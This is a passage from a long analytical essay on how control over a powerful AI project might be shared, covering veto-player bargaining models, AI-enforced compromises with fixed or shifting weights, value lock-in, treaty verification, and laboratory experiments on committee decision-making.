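| After his first proposal | 3/5 | 2/5 | 0 | Ada's, by letting her keep her 2/5 |
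| After his second proposal | 1 | 0 | 0 | Ben's, for nothing |

Ada votes to strip Ben of his share because she loses nothing by it, and Ben, who then has nothing left to lose, votes to strip Ada of hers. Ada hurts herself even more if she proposes first. She offers the veto player his 1/5 and takes the other 4/5, leaving Ben with nothing. Ben then has nothing to lose in the next vote, so the veto player needs only one proposal to take the whole budget. The proposer is chosen at random, and the veto player's turn comes every third round on average, so even the longer path, which requires two of his proposals, takes only about six rounds.

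More patient members are harder to buy. Say that Ada holds a share *s* and Ben holds nothing. The price of Ben's vote is

*d* = *δs* / (3 − 2*δ*),

where *δ* is the weight that members give the next round relative to this one.

If Ben refuses, he gets nothing now, but he has a one in three chance of proposing next round and taking all of *s* from Ada. Let *W* be the value to him of each unit of share he holds, including what it will bring him later. Let *X* be the value to him, at the start of a round, of having no share but a chance to propose. Then *X* = *sW*/3 + 2*δX*/3, because in the other two cases he either gets nothing and waits again or gets an offer worth no more to him than waiting. This gives *X* = *sW*/(3 − 2*δ*). He accepts *d* when *dW* is at least *δX*, which gives the formula.

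At a *δ* of 0.5, the veto player has to offer Ben a quarter of what he takes from Ada. That fraction rises to half at 0.75, three quarters at 0.9, and about 97% at 0.99. The veto player always gives Ben less than he takes from Ada, so he gains every time he proposes. Once either of the others has nothing, his share never falls, and he approaches full control without quite reaching it. Committees in Nunnari's laboratory experiments also moved toward full control by the veto player.

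A patient veto player sometimes votes for a smaller share for himself. He does this when the new division leaves another member with nothing, because that member will then accept little in exchange for a vote. The other members could easily mistake this concession for restraint.

### Who can propose

In Nunnari's model, the veto player gains nothing if he can never propose. He can refuse any deal that gives him less than his starting share, but the others have no reason to offer him more. If he has any chance of proposing, however small, he may still end up with nearly everything, though more slowly.

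Giving every member a veto would also prevent capture, but it would freeze the shares. Each member could keep her starting share forever by rejecting every change, and because the starting shares already add up to the whole budget, nobody could gain. One member can play the others against each other only if vetoes are unequally distributed.

A person who controls the proposals can get her way without a veto. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) analyses a group in which one person makes all the proposals, one after another. She gets the outcome she likes best, whatever the default was, even though the voters foresee everything she will do and she can't commit herself in advance. When the group is dividing something up, this requires that no voter has a veto and that there are enough rounds. An earlier version, *Who Controls the Agenda Controls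 the Polity* (2022), gives the number of rounds needed. If nine voters decide by simple majority, three rounds are enough, because she can leave out four of them each time. If eight of the nine must agree, she needs nine rounds. A chief executive who drafts every resolution that a board votes on is in a similar position, though real directors can usually put forward resolutions of their own.

### When the others protect each other

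Ada and Ben could each have refused to strip the other. The main disagreement in this literature is whether they would.

Sethi and Verriest (2025), in *Endogenous Limits on Veto Power in Dynamic Bargaining*, use almost the same model and find that the veto player can't always take everything. If Ada and Ben are patient and start with large shares, they protect each other. Each knows that accepting a deal at the other's expense would mean facing the veto player alone, so they permanently reject his offers and keep part of the budget. Sethi and Verriest report that this fits the existing experimental data better than earlier models do.

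Nunnari proves that only full capture can be stable if *δ* is below 3/5, but he finds equilibria with lasting shares for everyone if *δ* is above 0.68. He sets these equilibria aside because they fail two conditions he thinks behaviour should meet. Small changes in the default should lead to small changes in what members do, and proposers should choose consistently from the same options. Sethi and Verriest instead require that no group of members could do better by jointly switching to another credible plan, which selects the equilibrium with mutual protection.

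Sethi and Verriest's condition seems more natural for a few governments or directors who can talk privately and know what is at stake. But it assumes that Ada and Ben can trust any agreement they reach, and a veto player with a large budget would try hard to undermine that trust. *Coalitions in Repeated Games* (Ali and Liu, 2019) shows how he might do it. In its model of repeated negotiations, promises and punishments can keep the split fairly equal even though some players have vetoes. This arrangement becomes unstable once members can pay each other secretly, because nobody knows whom to punish.

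*Commitment, Conflict, and Status Quo in Bargaining* (2025) cites two older models, by Bowen and Zahran and by Richter, in which members also keep their demands moderate. In both models, this moderation depends on punishments that waste some of what the members are dividing. The controllers of an AI project might not want to rely on such punishments.

Sethi and Verriest also find that weakening the veto player a little can backfire. In an earlier version of their paper, Ada and Ben can stay allied only if the veto player proposes often enough. The likely reason is that when he proposes less, a member who has lost her share has a better chance of winning it back from the other, so each has less to fear from breaking the alliance. The veto player might therefore gain by giving up some of his power to propose. Together with Nunnari's result, this suggests that those drafting a founding agreement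 should either remove a veto player's right to propose entirely or think hard before reducing it.

### Very patient deciders

Patience makes gridlock worse, but it slows capture and may prevent it. People who expect their decisions to last for centuries therefore seem more likely to lock in a compromise than to lose control to one of them.

The slowing offers only limited reassurance. At a *δ* of 0.99, the veto player needs about 23 proposals to halve what the others hold, which takes about 70 rounds. A member with that *δ* also gives a payoff 70 rounds away about half the weight of one today. In any very patient group, the others' holdings shrink at nearly the same rate as the members discount future payoffs. The others accept the loss because most of it falls in a future they care less about. With a *δ* of 0.99 and one round a year, they would typically have less than a ten-thousandth of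 their starting share after a thousand years. That outcome matters in its own right to anyone worried about lock-in, even if the members give it little weight.

It is also unclear how patient real members would be. In these models, patience is the weight a member gives to the next round, *δ*, which depends on whether she expects to be there. A head of government with an even chance of losing office before the next renegotiation, and no interest in what happens to her successor, has a *δ* of at most 0.5, which is low enough for Nunnari's proof that only capture is stable to apply. A permanent institution would be more patient, as would a ruler who expected AI to keep him in power. So a group might be most open to capture in its first years, while its members still answer to voters or shareholders, and most prone to gridlock afterwards, when the veto player may already hold most of the budget.

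### Shares and values

Whether capture or gridlock is the greater danger also depends on what the members are bargaining over. In Nunnari's model, they divide something that they all want and that can be split into any amounts, so some offer will always win a member's vote. He contrasts this with a 2017 model by Diermeier, Egorov and Sonin, in which members divide identical objects that can't be split. In that model, patient members without a veto can protect each other by holding equal amounts, partly because the veto player can't take a little at a time. A project that allocated votes or data centres in a few large blocks might be slightly harder to capture for the same reason.

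Ada and Ben's choice between L and R is more like a dispute over values, such as which religious or political principles an alignment target should contain. Dziuda and Loeper expect their results to hold with more than two options, as long as members disagree and can't compensate one another. If Ben could pay Ada enough to accept L in years when it is much better, and pay her again to keep it or give it up, they could avoid most of the deadlock.

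An AI project would face both kinds of question at once. A government that cares more about computing power than about the details of the alignment target could trade its vote on the target for more computing power. Such trades would break deadlocks over values, but they would also let a veto player who has been accumulating computing power use it to get a target closer to its own values. If the founding agreement banned these trades, that player would have to persuade the others instead, but the group would be more likely to stay stuck with the first target it agreed on.

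## Models of a compromise written into an AI system

Ada and Ben could not reach a compromise because neither could promise not to veto a later return to the old policy. If they jointly built an AI system to carry out their agreement, and neither could override the system, they wouldn't have to trust each other. Many compromises that now fail would become possible, and some would be very hard to undo.

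### Promises that no one can enforce

War raises the same difficulty on a larger scale. Both sides lose something by fighting, and Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, shows that under broad conditions there is therefore a deal that both would prefer. One of his explanations for why states fail to reach it is the commitment problem, in which both sides would prefer a deal but at least one of them would have reason to break it later. He gives the example of two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than have a gunfight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise not to. Dealing with each other repeatedly doesn't help, because the one who gets shot can't retaliate.

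The problem also arises when one side is about to become stronger. In a simple version of Fearon's model, two countries divide something worth 1 a year. Each values next year's share at 90% of this year's, so having all of it for ever is worth 10. War reduces each side's payoff by 1 and gives the winner everything. This year each country is equally likely to win, so fighting is worth 4 to each (half of 10, minus 1), while an even split for ever is worth 5.

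But next year a new AI system will raise the first country's chance of winning to 90%. Fighting will then be worth nothing to the second country, so the first can demand the whole amount every year. Even if the first country gives up everything this year, the second gets only 1 in total, so it does better to attack now and get 4. Both would have preferred the even split, but the first country can't promise to keep to it once it is stronger. *Will Competition over Advanced AI Lead to War*, a forum post, applies Fearon's argument to superintelligence and argues that there is a significant risk of pre-emptive war as one state gets close to building it.

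Powell (2006) argues that even disputes over things that can't be divided are really commitment problems. For example, two rivals could toss a coin for a throne if each trusted the other to accept the result.

Finnveden and colleagues suggest that rivals who disagree about values could jointly design AI systems that represent all their interests, then give those systems enough military power to enforce the compromise. They call this idea speculative. They also think that the difficulty of reaching agreement is a much bigger obstacle to lock-in than the economic cost. If so, a technology that makes agreements binding would make lock-in more likely, even if it also promoted peace.

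### Checking the other side's AI

Such an agreement doesn't require a single dominant power. In his essay for Forethought, MacAskill describes two countries that keep separate forces but align all their military and law-enforcement AI with a treaty. Each would have to verify that the other had done so. He thinks this verification would be possible in principle if researchers got good enough at interpretability, the study of what a network's weights represent. He expects both countries would want some treaties of this kind, though not necessarily permanent ones, to avoid the losses from war and economic conflict. An AI could enforce an expiry date as reliably as any other term, which would help preserve sunset clauses that members might otherwise drop.

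Verification is probably the weakest part of the scheme. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how a country with overwhelmingly powerful AI could reassure other countries. Writing respect for their sovereignty into its models' specifications might help, but training sometimes fails to produce the behaviour a specification describes. Countries also lack ways to prove to each other that their systems have particular properties, and this could remain true even if alignment research goes well.

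An inspector might also face a state that spends billions of dollars on evading the checks, as *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes. Thorough inspection could give away military secrets and help a rival catch up, so *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes adding mechanisms to AI chips that would act as a trusted third party, confirming that a state is following the rules without revealing much else. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), researchers have studied many such mechanisms but have a limited understanding of how to combine them without creating new weaknesses.

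A consortium that builds one system should have an easier time than two countries with separate armies, because all its members can watch the training. They would still have to make sure that the member hosting the data centres wasn't training another system in secret.

### Fixed weights

Suppose that the members solve all this and have to decide what their system should do when they want different things. The standard answer comes from a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. It scores how good an outcome is for each member with a number, her utility. If the members agree on how likely every outcome is, and the system must never choose a plan when another would be better for one member and no worse for the rest, then it has to maximise a weighted sum of their utilities:

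*w*<sub>A</sub>*U*<sub>A</sub> + *w*<sub>B</sub>*U*<sub>B</sub>.

The weights stay the same for ever, so the members only have to bargain over them once.

The theorem doesn't determine what the weights should be. A system that served Ada and ignored Ben, with weights of 1 and 0, would satisfy it. Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, expects the weights to reflect each side's chance of winning if the two fought instead of compromising, even if that seems unfair. If he is right, a permanent compromise would preserve the balance of power that existed when the members signed it.

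### Weights that shift

Real members also disagree about what will happen. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) proves that the weights must then change as events show who was right. *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (Desai, Critch and Russell, 2018) gives a shorter version of the proof and tests the idea on a simple AI agent.

The reason is fairly simple. Before the system starts, the members want the plan with the highest weighted sum of expected utilities, and each works out her own expectation using her own beliefs. The plan has to cover everything the system might observe. What it does after an observation *o* adds this much to the sum:

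*w*<sub>A</sub>*P*<sub>A</sub>(*o*)*E*<sub>A</sub>[*U*<sub>A</sub> | *o*] + *w*<sub>B</sub>*P*<sub>B</sub>(*o*)*E*<sub>B</sub>[*U*<sub>B</sub> | *o*].

Here *P*<sub>A</sub>(*o*) is the probability Ada gave *o* in advance, and *E*<sub>A</sub>[*U*<sub>A</sub> | *o*] is the utility she expects once *o* has happened. So after *o*, the system should act as if Ada's weight were *w*<sub>A</sub>*P*<sub>A</sub>(*o*) and Ben's were *w*<sub>B</sub>*P*<sub>B</sub>(*o*). If they gave *o* the same probability, the ratio between their weights doesn't change, which is Harsanyi's case. Otherwise, whoever thought *o* was more likely gains weight relative to the other.

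Critch's example is a robot that divides a cake between its two owners. Each values half the cake at 20 and the whole cake at 30. One is 90% sure that the robot's sensors will show the cake as red, and the other is 90% sure that they will show it as green. Both prefer giving the whole cake to whoever turns out to be right, since each expects 27 from that plan and only 20 from an even split. No system with fixed weights would carry out this plan. If both weights are between 1/3 and 2/3, it always splits the cake evenly, and if they are more unequal, it gives the whole cake to the same person whatever the colour.

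The shift can be fast. Suppose Ada and Ben start with equal weights. Each year some event either happens or doesn't, and Ada always gives it a probability of 0.9 while Ben gives it 0.3. If it happens once, Ada's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Ben's becomes 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15. Rescaled to add to 1, these are 0.75 and 0.25. If it happens again, they become 0.675 and 0.075, or 0.9 and 0.1 after rescaling.

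| What has happened | Ada's weight | Ben's weight |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| The event, once | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| The event, twice | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| The event, three times | 0.96 | 0.04 |
| The event twice, then a year without it | 0.56 | 0.44 |

If they were dividing Critch's cake, Ada would get all of it after one occurrence of the event, because her weight would be above 2/3. Ben would still have signed, because he thinks there is a 70% chance that the event won't happen, in which case he gets the whole cake. He therefore expects 21 from the deal rather than 20. Before the first year, Ada and Ben each expect their own weight to average 0.69 after it, though they can't both be right.

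This is very close to capture, although nobody has broken a rule or seized anything. The system does almost exactly what Ada would want, even though she doesn't command it. She doesn't have to be a good forecaster for this to happen. If Ada and Ben never revise their probabilities and the event happens in more than about 64% of years, nearly all the weight eventually goes to her. If it happens less often, nearly all of it goes to Ben. At 60%, both are off by 30 percentage points, and Ben ends up with almost all the weight.

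How much this matters depends on what the members want. If half the cake were worth 28 rather than 20, the system would still split it evenly with weights of 0.9 and 0.1. Members therefore have some protection if a modest share nearly satisfies them, but very little if they always want more.

In their experiment, Desai and colleagues put an agent on a grid with two goals, one for each of its owners. The first owner believed that every move would succeed, while the second believed that 20% would fail. The agent first moved towards the second owner's goal. After eight successful moves in a row, which had multiplied the first owner's relative weight by about six, it turned towards the first owner's goal. In another run, the first move failed. The first owner's weight then fell to zero and could never recover, because that owner had given a failed move a probability of zero.

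Desai and colleagues also estimated the losing owner's expectations over time. In the first run, the second owner's expectations stayed high until the agent turned, then fell sharply. They warn that a losing party might be tempted to stop cooperating. In an ordinary alliance, this temptation would limit how far the weights could shift, because the stronger member would have to offer the weaker one something to stay. An AI that enforced the deal would remove the weaker member's option to leave, which is its best protection.

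### Refusing the bet

The members could decide not to let their system settle bets of this kind. Brandl (2020) describes an objection by the economist Philippe Mongin, who points out that people can agree on a plan for incompatible reasons. Both owners of the cake-dividing robot like the winner-takes-all plan only because they disagree about the colour. Whichever colour appears, the plan gives them a combined value of 30, while an even split would have given them 40.

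Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler propose that a group should have to follow its members' unanimous preferences only when the members agree about the odds. They show that the group's utility is then a weighted sum of the members' utilities with fixed weights, as in Harsanyi's theorem, and that its beliefs are a weighted average of the members' beliefs. If the two owners' beliefs count equally, red and green are equally likely, and the winner-takes-all plan is worth only 15 to each owner, so the robot splits the cake.

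This seems a better rule for people who are deciding something permanent. Ada's forecasts would gain influence as they proved right, because the system would update its averaged beliefs, but her aims would keep their starting weight. But the rule requires the members to give up a plan they both want when they sign. Ada would give up 7 by her own estimate (27 minus 20) and Ben only 1, so the more confident member is likely to resist the rule harder.

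There are other reasons to expect smaller shifts than in the worked example. Critch assumes that the members know each other's beliefs and still disagree, but Fearon cites a 1976 result by the economist Robert Aumann that fully rational people who start from the same assumptions can't knowingly disagree about a probability. Members who learn from events would also tend to make more similar predictions over time, so their weights would eventually settle, though perhaps far from where they began. However, Critch points out that members may have reason to lie about their beliefs, their utilities and how well they would do without a deal.

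An AI-enforced compromise with fixed weights looks like a frozen compromise, while one with shifting weights can move towards capture. Neither leaves later decision-makers much room to choose unless the members add other terms to the deal.

### Merging values or dividing resources

Members could divide what they control and let each use her share as she likes, instead of giving one system a mixture of their values. Which option is better depends on how compatible their values are.

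Tomasik imagines a race to build AGI between deep ecologists, who want to preserve wild ecosystems, and animal welfarists, who want to end the suffering in them. Each side has an even chance of winning, and values victory at 100 and defeat at 0, so racing is worth 50 to each. They could instead agree to remove 60% of the suffering wild animals, starting with the ones that matter least to the ecologists, such as many insects. Each side might value this at about 60, more than the 50 it could expect from racing. The compromise works because each side cares much more about some parts of the outcome than others.

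In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill make a broader case for trade between moral views. Sometimes the best trade is to divide resources. People with common-sense values might be happy with the Milky Way, for example, and leave all the other galaxies to total utilitarians, who want as much wellbeing as possible. Both groups would get almost everything they wanted. In other cases it is better to combine the groups' goals. If one group cares about bliss and another about wisdom, a society of people who are both blissful and wise could be worth far more to each group than half the resources. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect that superintelligence could make such agreements "iron-clad" and easy to negotiate.

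They are less hopeful about people who value resources in direct proportion to their quantity and want them used in a very specific way. Two groups who worship different gods may have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist, because no act of worship can satisfy both. Tomasik adds that some people might refuse any division. For example, if someone thinks the value of a brain rises with the square of its size, an even chance of getting all the matter in the universe is worth twice as much to them as a guarantee of half.

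Dividing resources probably leaves more options open for the future than merging values does. Each member can change her mind about her own share without anyone's consent, whereas a change to a joint target could get stuck in the gridlock that Dziuda and Loeper describe. But somebody has to enforce the boundaries. Tomasik notes that factions dividing up space could cheat by settling more than their share, which they couldn't do if every probe carried the same agreed mixture of values.

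The result of a bargain also depends on when it is made. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that people might now give up a great deal of the distant future in exchange for ordinary comforts, but will be harder to satisfy once they are very rich and have those comforts. The result also depends on who holds power. A small group may include nobody with the right moral views, and a majority may ban things that it doesn't care about but a minority values highly.

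### Threats

An AI that makes promises credible can also make threats credible. In Moorhouse and MacAskill's example, Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, so she commits herself to mistreating large numbers of them unless he gives her some of his resources. Whether or not he agrees, Bob may think the world is worse than it would have been if Alice had never existed.

Moorhouse and MacAskill think that threats could undo much of the benefit of moral trade. If bad things matter more than good ones, or take far fewer resources to produce, then using even a small fraction of all resources to carry out threats could cancel most of the value of the future. People with good values may also be less willing to make threats, and could lose most of what they have to people who do. Moorhouse and MacAskill say they haven't studied the problem in depth, and public writing on it is scarce.

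Merging looks safer than dividing in one respect. A member with her own share can carry out a threat, while members who control everything through one joint system could design it to refuse to carry out threats. But they would have to agree on this at the start, and Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that everyone would accept a legal system that reliably prevented threats.

### Revising the deal

The terms of a compromise don't have to be permanent. Ada and Ben could tell their system to reopen the weights to negotiation every twenty years, and it would keep to that schedule more reliably than a parliament would.

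How much this achieved would again depend on the default. If the current weights stayed in force until both members agreed to new ones, Ada would have no reason to give up a weight of 0.9. If the weights instead returned to 0.5 each on the set date, Ben could recover from a run of bad luck. When they signed, both would expect to gain less from their bets, but neither could end up with almost nothing permanently.

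A group can gradually settle its values even if it holds every scheduled revision. Finnveden and colleagues describe a group that is reluctant to fix any particular values and begins by making society stable in other ways. Over hundreds of years, its members grow more confident about what they want and less likely ever to depart from it. Lock-in may not happen at any single moment. This resembles MacAskill's "lock-in escape velocity". He thinks that even a world that at first committed only to a few minimal moral norms could be drawn into much fuller lock-in.

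The group would also have an immediate reason to start strengthening its institutions. If AI speeds up social and technological change, people could live through many wars and shifts of power in a single year, so even rulers who only wanted to be safe in their own lifetimes would need much more stable institutions. Once they had built those, making them last much longer might take little extra effort.

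Finnveden and colleagues also argue that if a society has some fixed chance each year of entering a state that never ends, it will almost certainly enter one eventually. If that chance is 1% a year, the probability that the society has not yet entered such a state is 37% after a century and 5% after three.

Some of this settling would be harmless or even good, if people stopped changing their minds because they had considered the alternatives over centuries of honest argument. But views could also settle for worse reasons. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect many people to choose AI advisers who share their starting assumptions, as politicians do with human advisers now. MacAskill also expects most new beings to be AIs whose preferences somebody has chosen, and thinks parents may be able to choose their children's values too. A vote every twenty years is unlikely to change much if the founders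 can decide what their successors will want.

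## Laboratory experiments with committees

All of the models so far assume that members find and make their best move. Economists have tested several of these models, and some simpler ideas about groups, by paying students to sit on small committees. The students made a lot of mistakes, which in one case reversed the ranking of two voting rules.

### The same people, alone and together

Laboratory experiments can easily compare a group with one person from the same pool. Blinder and Morgan (2000) made almost exactly this comparison in *Are Two Heads Better Than One?*. Blinder had been vice chairman of the US Federal Reserve, and the experience left him thinking that committees are slow to act. He and Morgan ran two experiments, each with 20 groups of five, mostly Princeton undergraduates. The students played alone, then as a group, then alone again, so the experiments compared the same people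 in both settings.

In the first game, a computer drew balls from an urn that began half red and half blue. Within the first ten draws, the mix changed to 70% of one colour, and the players had to say which. They started each round with 40 points, gained 60 for a correct answer and lost one for each draw between the change and their answer. Groups averaged 86.8 points and individuals 83.7. Groups were right 89.3% of the time and individuals 84.3%. Groups took 6.6 draws to answer and individuals 6.4, which isn't a statistically significant difference.

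The second game imitated a central bank. Students set interest rates for a simulated economy and tried to keep unemployment near 5% and inflation near 2% over 20 quarters, with a shock at some point in the first ten. On average, groups reacted 2.30 quarters after the shock and individuals 2.45, again with no significant difference. Groups outscored individuals by almost the same margin as in the urn game (3.7%).

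These figures measure how much information people wanted before they acted. Blinder and Morgan didn't record clock time, but they are sure the groups took longer.

*Are two heads better than one?*, the 2005 version of the study, rules out the explanation that groups did better simply by following their average, median or best member. Groups' timing also varied less than individuals' did, so they were less likely to act extremely early or late. That matters for an irreversible decision, where acting much too early could be the worst mistake. But the five students in each group all wanted the same thing and saw the same data, which probably wouldn't be true of five governments.

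Half the groups started under majority rule and half under unanimity, and each later switched to the other rule. The rule made no significant difference to their scores. Once three or four students agreed, the others nearly always joined them at once, so most decisions under majority rule ended up unanimous.

### Hasty majorities

The voting rule mattered much more in a later experiment, in which members could see one another's votes but did not talk around a shared computer. In *Individual and Collective Information Acquisition* (Reshidi, Lizzeri and colleagues, 2022), 254 participants guessed which of two equally likely states was true. A correct guess paid $2, and waiting for more evidence cost 40 cents a minute. The screen showed the current probability of each state, so participants did not have to calculate it.

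Evidence kept arriving for 130 of the participants until they chose to stop. To maximise expected earnings, they should have waited until one state was 81% likely. This threshold was the same for individuals and for groups of three under either voting rule, because all members of a group received the same payoff.

| Who decided | Average probability of being right | Average wait | Expected earnings per round |
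|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 77% | 34 seconds | $1.32 |
| Three, by majority | 73% | 23 seconds | $1.31 |
| Three, unanimously | 82% | 47 seconds | $1.33 |
| Best strategy | 81% | 39 seconds | $1.36 |

Earnings, which follow from the first two columns, barely differ because majority groups' lower waiting costs offset most of what they lost through more frequent errors. They guessed wrong 27% of the time, compared with 18% under unanimity. If a wrong guess were permanent and very harmful, waiting another 24 seconds would be well worth it. Majority groups might also wait longer if more were at stake, but the experiment didn't test this.

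The unanimous groups were accurate because the last person to be convinced decided when to stop. Reshidi and colleagues simulated groups by combining data from people who had played alone, and the simulated unanimous groups behaved like the real ones. The real majority groups were hastier than the simulated ones, possibly because members want to have a say, and under majority rule two of them can decide the vote before the third has cast hers.

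People also lowered their standards as they waited. In the last 15 rounds of the majority treatment, each extra five seconds reduced the probability at which groups stopped by almost one percentage point, according to the 2024 *Online Appendix* to *Sequential Sampling by Individuals and Groups* (2025). The published study again finds that unanimous groups did best overall.

The other 124 participants had to choose their waiting time in advance. Majority groups chose 36 seconds and individuals chose 42, when 30 would have been best. Majority groups were slightly more accurate this way than when they could stop at any moment. Reshidi and colleagues suggest that fixing the waiting time might be useful when a decision affects a large population, to whom the committee's time matters very little. The founders of an AI project could similarly set a minimum testing period before any vote to give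 a system permanent powers.

In some conditions of experiments by Figueroa and colleagues, people were more willing to vote for information in a group than to pay for it when deciding alone, so groups don't always rush their decisions.

### A chance to stop before committing

In *Collective Experimentation*, Freer, Martinelli and Wang (2019) tested a short version of Strulovici's model on 96 undergraduates at George Mason University. Groups of three chose between a safe policy that paid everyone 350 tokens and a risky one that was equally likely to pay each member 500 or 50. A trial of the risky policy had two stages. At each stage, a member who stood to earn 500 from it had an even chance of finding out. After the second stage, the group adopted one policy for good.

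Half of the students voted by simple majority before the trial, between its two stages and at the end. The other half had no middle vote, so any trial that began ran through both stages. Everyone played 15 rounds, in a new group each time.

In theory, groups do better without the middle vote, because if exactly one member has good news after the first stage, fear of the loser trap should lead the other two to stop the trial. The table compares each group's total earnings with the 1,050 tokens it would have received by always choosing the safe policy. The theoretical figures follow from the payoffs and probabilities in the experiment.

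| | Theory | All rounds | First five rounds | Last five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote at every stage | +32 | −3 | −20 | +8 |
| No middle vote | +47 | −14 | −27 | −1 |

The supposedly inferior rule did better throughout. The gap of 11 tokens is only about 1% of the safe policy's payoff, but statistically significant. More strikingly, both sets of groups did worse on average than if they had never tried the risky policy.

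The main reason was overoptimism. Members with no good news by the end could expect only 140 tokens from the risky policy, so they should have voted against it. Yet when just one member had good news, groups that reached the final vote adopted the policy about 37% of the time. Freer and colleagues argue that risk aversion and a dislike of inequality can't explain this, since both would make people more cautious.

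The middle vote helped by ending some trials before the group could make that mistake. In theory, groups should always have stopped after one member's success and continued after none, but they stopped only 33% of the time after one success and 41% of the time after none. Groups with the middle vote also missed some good policies. When at least two members had good news by the end, or would have had it if the trial had continued, these groups adopted the risky policy 75% of the time, compared with 94% for groups without it.

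Students got better at the final vote with practice, but not at the middle one. Freer and colleagues calculate that even a constant error rate of 5–10% would keep the middle vote worthwhile. Their result supports adding chances to stop before an irreversible step, even when a perfectly rational group wouldn't need them. But no participants decided alone, so the experiment can't show whether sharing control makes people more cautious.

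### How fast a veto player gains

To test his model of capture by a veto player, Nunnari recruited 96 undergraduates at the University of California San Diego. They played the game from his model in committees of three. Each committee had one randomly chosen veto player and 60 tokens, worth $2, to divide every round.

After each round, a die roll determined whether the game continued. The probability of continuing was 3/4 (*δ* = 0.75) in half of the sessions and 1/2 (*δ* = 0.5) in the other half. The members couldn't talk to one another.

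The veto player's average share rose over time, and it rose faster in the impatient committees. He had at least two thirds of the tokens in 36% of rounds in the patient committees and 43% in the impatient ones. Once he had that much, he still had it in the next round 97–98% of the time, which made this the most persistent kind of division.

As the model predicts, veto players took tokens from the richer of the other two members and gave some of them to the poorer one, whose vote they needed. In the proposals that passed, veto players in patient committees took about 17 tokens on average, gave away 9 and kept 8. In impatient committees, they took about 21, gave away 8 and kept 13.

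Fairly equal divisions often survived, which was the clearest departure from the theory. In the equilibrium that Nunnari focuses on, the committee would abandon such a division immediately, but in the laboratory a division that gave everyone at least a quarter of the tokens lasted from one round to the next 80% of the time in patient committees and 55% of the time in impatient ones.

Nunnari's transition rates give a rough idea of how quickly the veto player captures the tokens. If a committee starts from a fairly equal division and each new division depends only on the one before it, then after five rounds the veto player would have at least two thirds of the tokens in about a quarter of patient committees and nearly half of impatient ones.

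Sethi and Verriest's explanation is that members without a veto protect each other, but the votes give this only limited support. In patient committees, each of these members responded to what the veto player offered them, but not measurably to what he offered the other member without a veto. In impatient committees, they were less likely to accept a proposal that was generous to that other member. Equal divisions also survived fairly often at a *δ* of 0.5, where Nunnari proves that only full capture can be stable. Habit or a sense of fairness may have slowed the veto player as much as any alliance did, though averages could hide a few committees in which the members did protect each other.

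### Vetoes, delay and private deals

A veto works differently when there is no earlier deal to fall back on. In *Veto power in committees*, Kagel, Sung and Winter (2010) studied three-person committees, with and without a veto player, that divided a sum of money once. The sum shrank by 5% after each rejected proposal in some committees and by 50% in others, according to *Dissertation abstract* (2007), which describes the same design.

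Committees with a veto player took longer to agree than those without one, especially when delay cost members little money, although theory predicts that every committee will agree at once. Most of the extra delay arose because members without a veto struggled to get their proposals passed, according to the survey *Legislative Bargaining Experiments* (2020). Veto players did particularly well when they also made the proposal, though they took less than the theory predicts. Members without a veto were the most willing to compromise. They also tended to favour each other when proposing and voting, but this did not earn them more money.

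Kagel and colleagues also ran a treatment that separated the veto from the right to propose, and found that the veto mattered more. This seems to contradict Nunnari's theoretical result that a veto player who can never propose gains nothing. The difference probably comes from what happens when no proposal passes. In Nunnari's game, the others can keep the existing division, so they don't need to offer the veto player anything for his consent, whereas in Kagel and colleagues' one-off game they get nothing until he agrees. A founding agreement that lapses when talks fail would therefore give a veto player much more bargaining power than one that stays in force.

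Talking also changes the outcome, and the effect depends on the voting rule. In experiments covered by the survey, Agranov and Tergiman let committees exchange messages before each proposal. Under majority rule, most messages were private, and members competed for a place in the winning coalition by naming the lowest share they would accept. The proposer kept more than in committees that couldn't talk. Under unanimity, members mostly talked publicly about fairness, and they agreed sooner and on more equal shares than they did without communication.

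When committee members cannot communicate, requiring unanimity tends to slow agreement. Miller and Vanberg found more delay in three-member committees under unanimity than under majority rule. When they compared committees of three and seven, size made no difference to how often decisions were delayed under unanimity, but under majority rule the larger committees had delays more often.

In Merkel and Vanberg's experiment, every second of negotiation raised the chance that it would end with no deal. Requiring unanimity led to longer talks and more breakdowns, especially when some members would get more than others if talks failed. An AI project might well have this problem, since the member hosting the data centres would lose much less from a breakdown than the rest.

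### Extreme groups and stubborn members

The economists gave their subjects fixed payoffs, so nobody could be talked into wanting something else. Social psychologists have studied how groups change what their members think.

In 1969, Serge Moscovici and Marisa Zavalloni asked French secondary-school students, in groups of four, to discuss Charles de Gaulle and Americans. The students began mildly favourable to de Gaulle and mildly unfavourable to Americans, and both attitudes were stronger after the discussion. This is *group polarisation*, in which discussion pushes people further in the direction they already lean.

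Researchers have since found the effect on many topics. Daniel Isenberg concluded in a 1986 meta-analysis that people shift partly because they compare themselves with the others, and more because they hear new arguments for their own side. But groups don't reliably become more extreme in the deliberative polls organised by the political scientist James Fishkin, where participants get balanced briefings and trained moderators.

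A board full of people who favour rapid deployment could therefore end up keener on it than a randomly chosen member would have been. This weakens the case for sharing control among people who already agree. A consortium of rivals should be less vulnerable to polarisation, because its members would hear arguments for both sides. Polarisation may also be a reason to keep a committee small. Sibert, in *Central Banking by Committee*, reviews research on committee size and polarisation and suggests that the ideal monetary policy committee may not have many more than five members.

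A consistent minority can also influence a group, though the effect was small in another 1969 experiment. Moscovici, Lage and Naffrechoux showed blue slides to groups of six, two of whom were secretly working for the experimenters. When those two called every slide green, the other four said green about 8% of the time. When the two said green only two thirds of the time, the figure fell to about 1%, and in groups without them it was close to zero.

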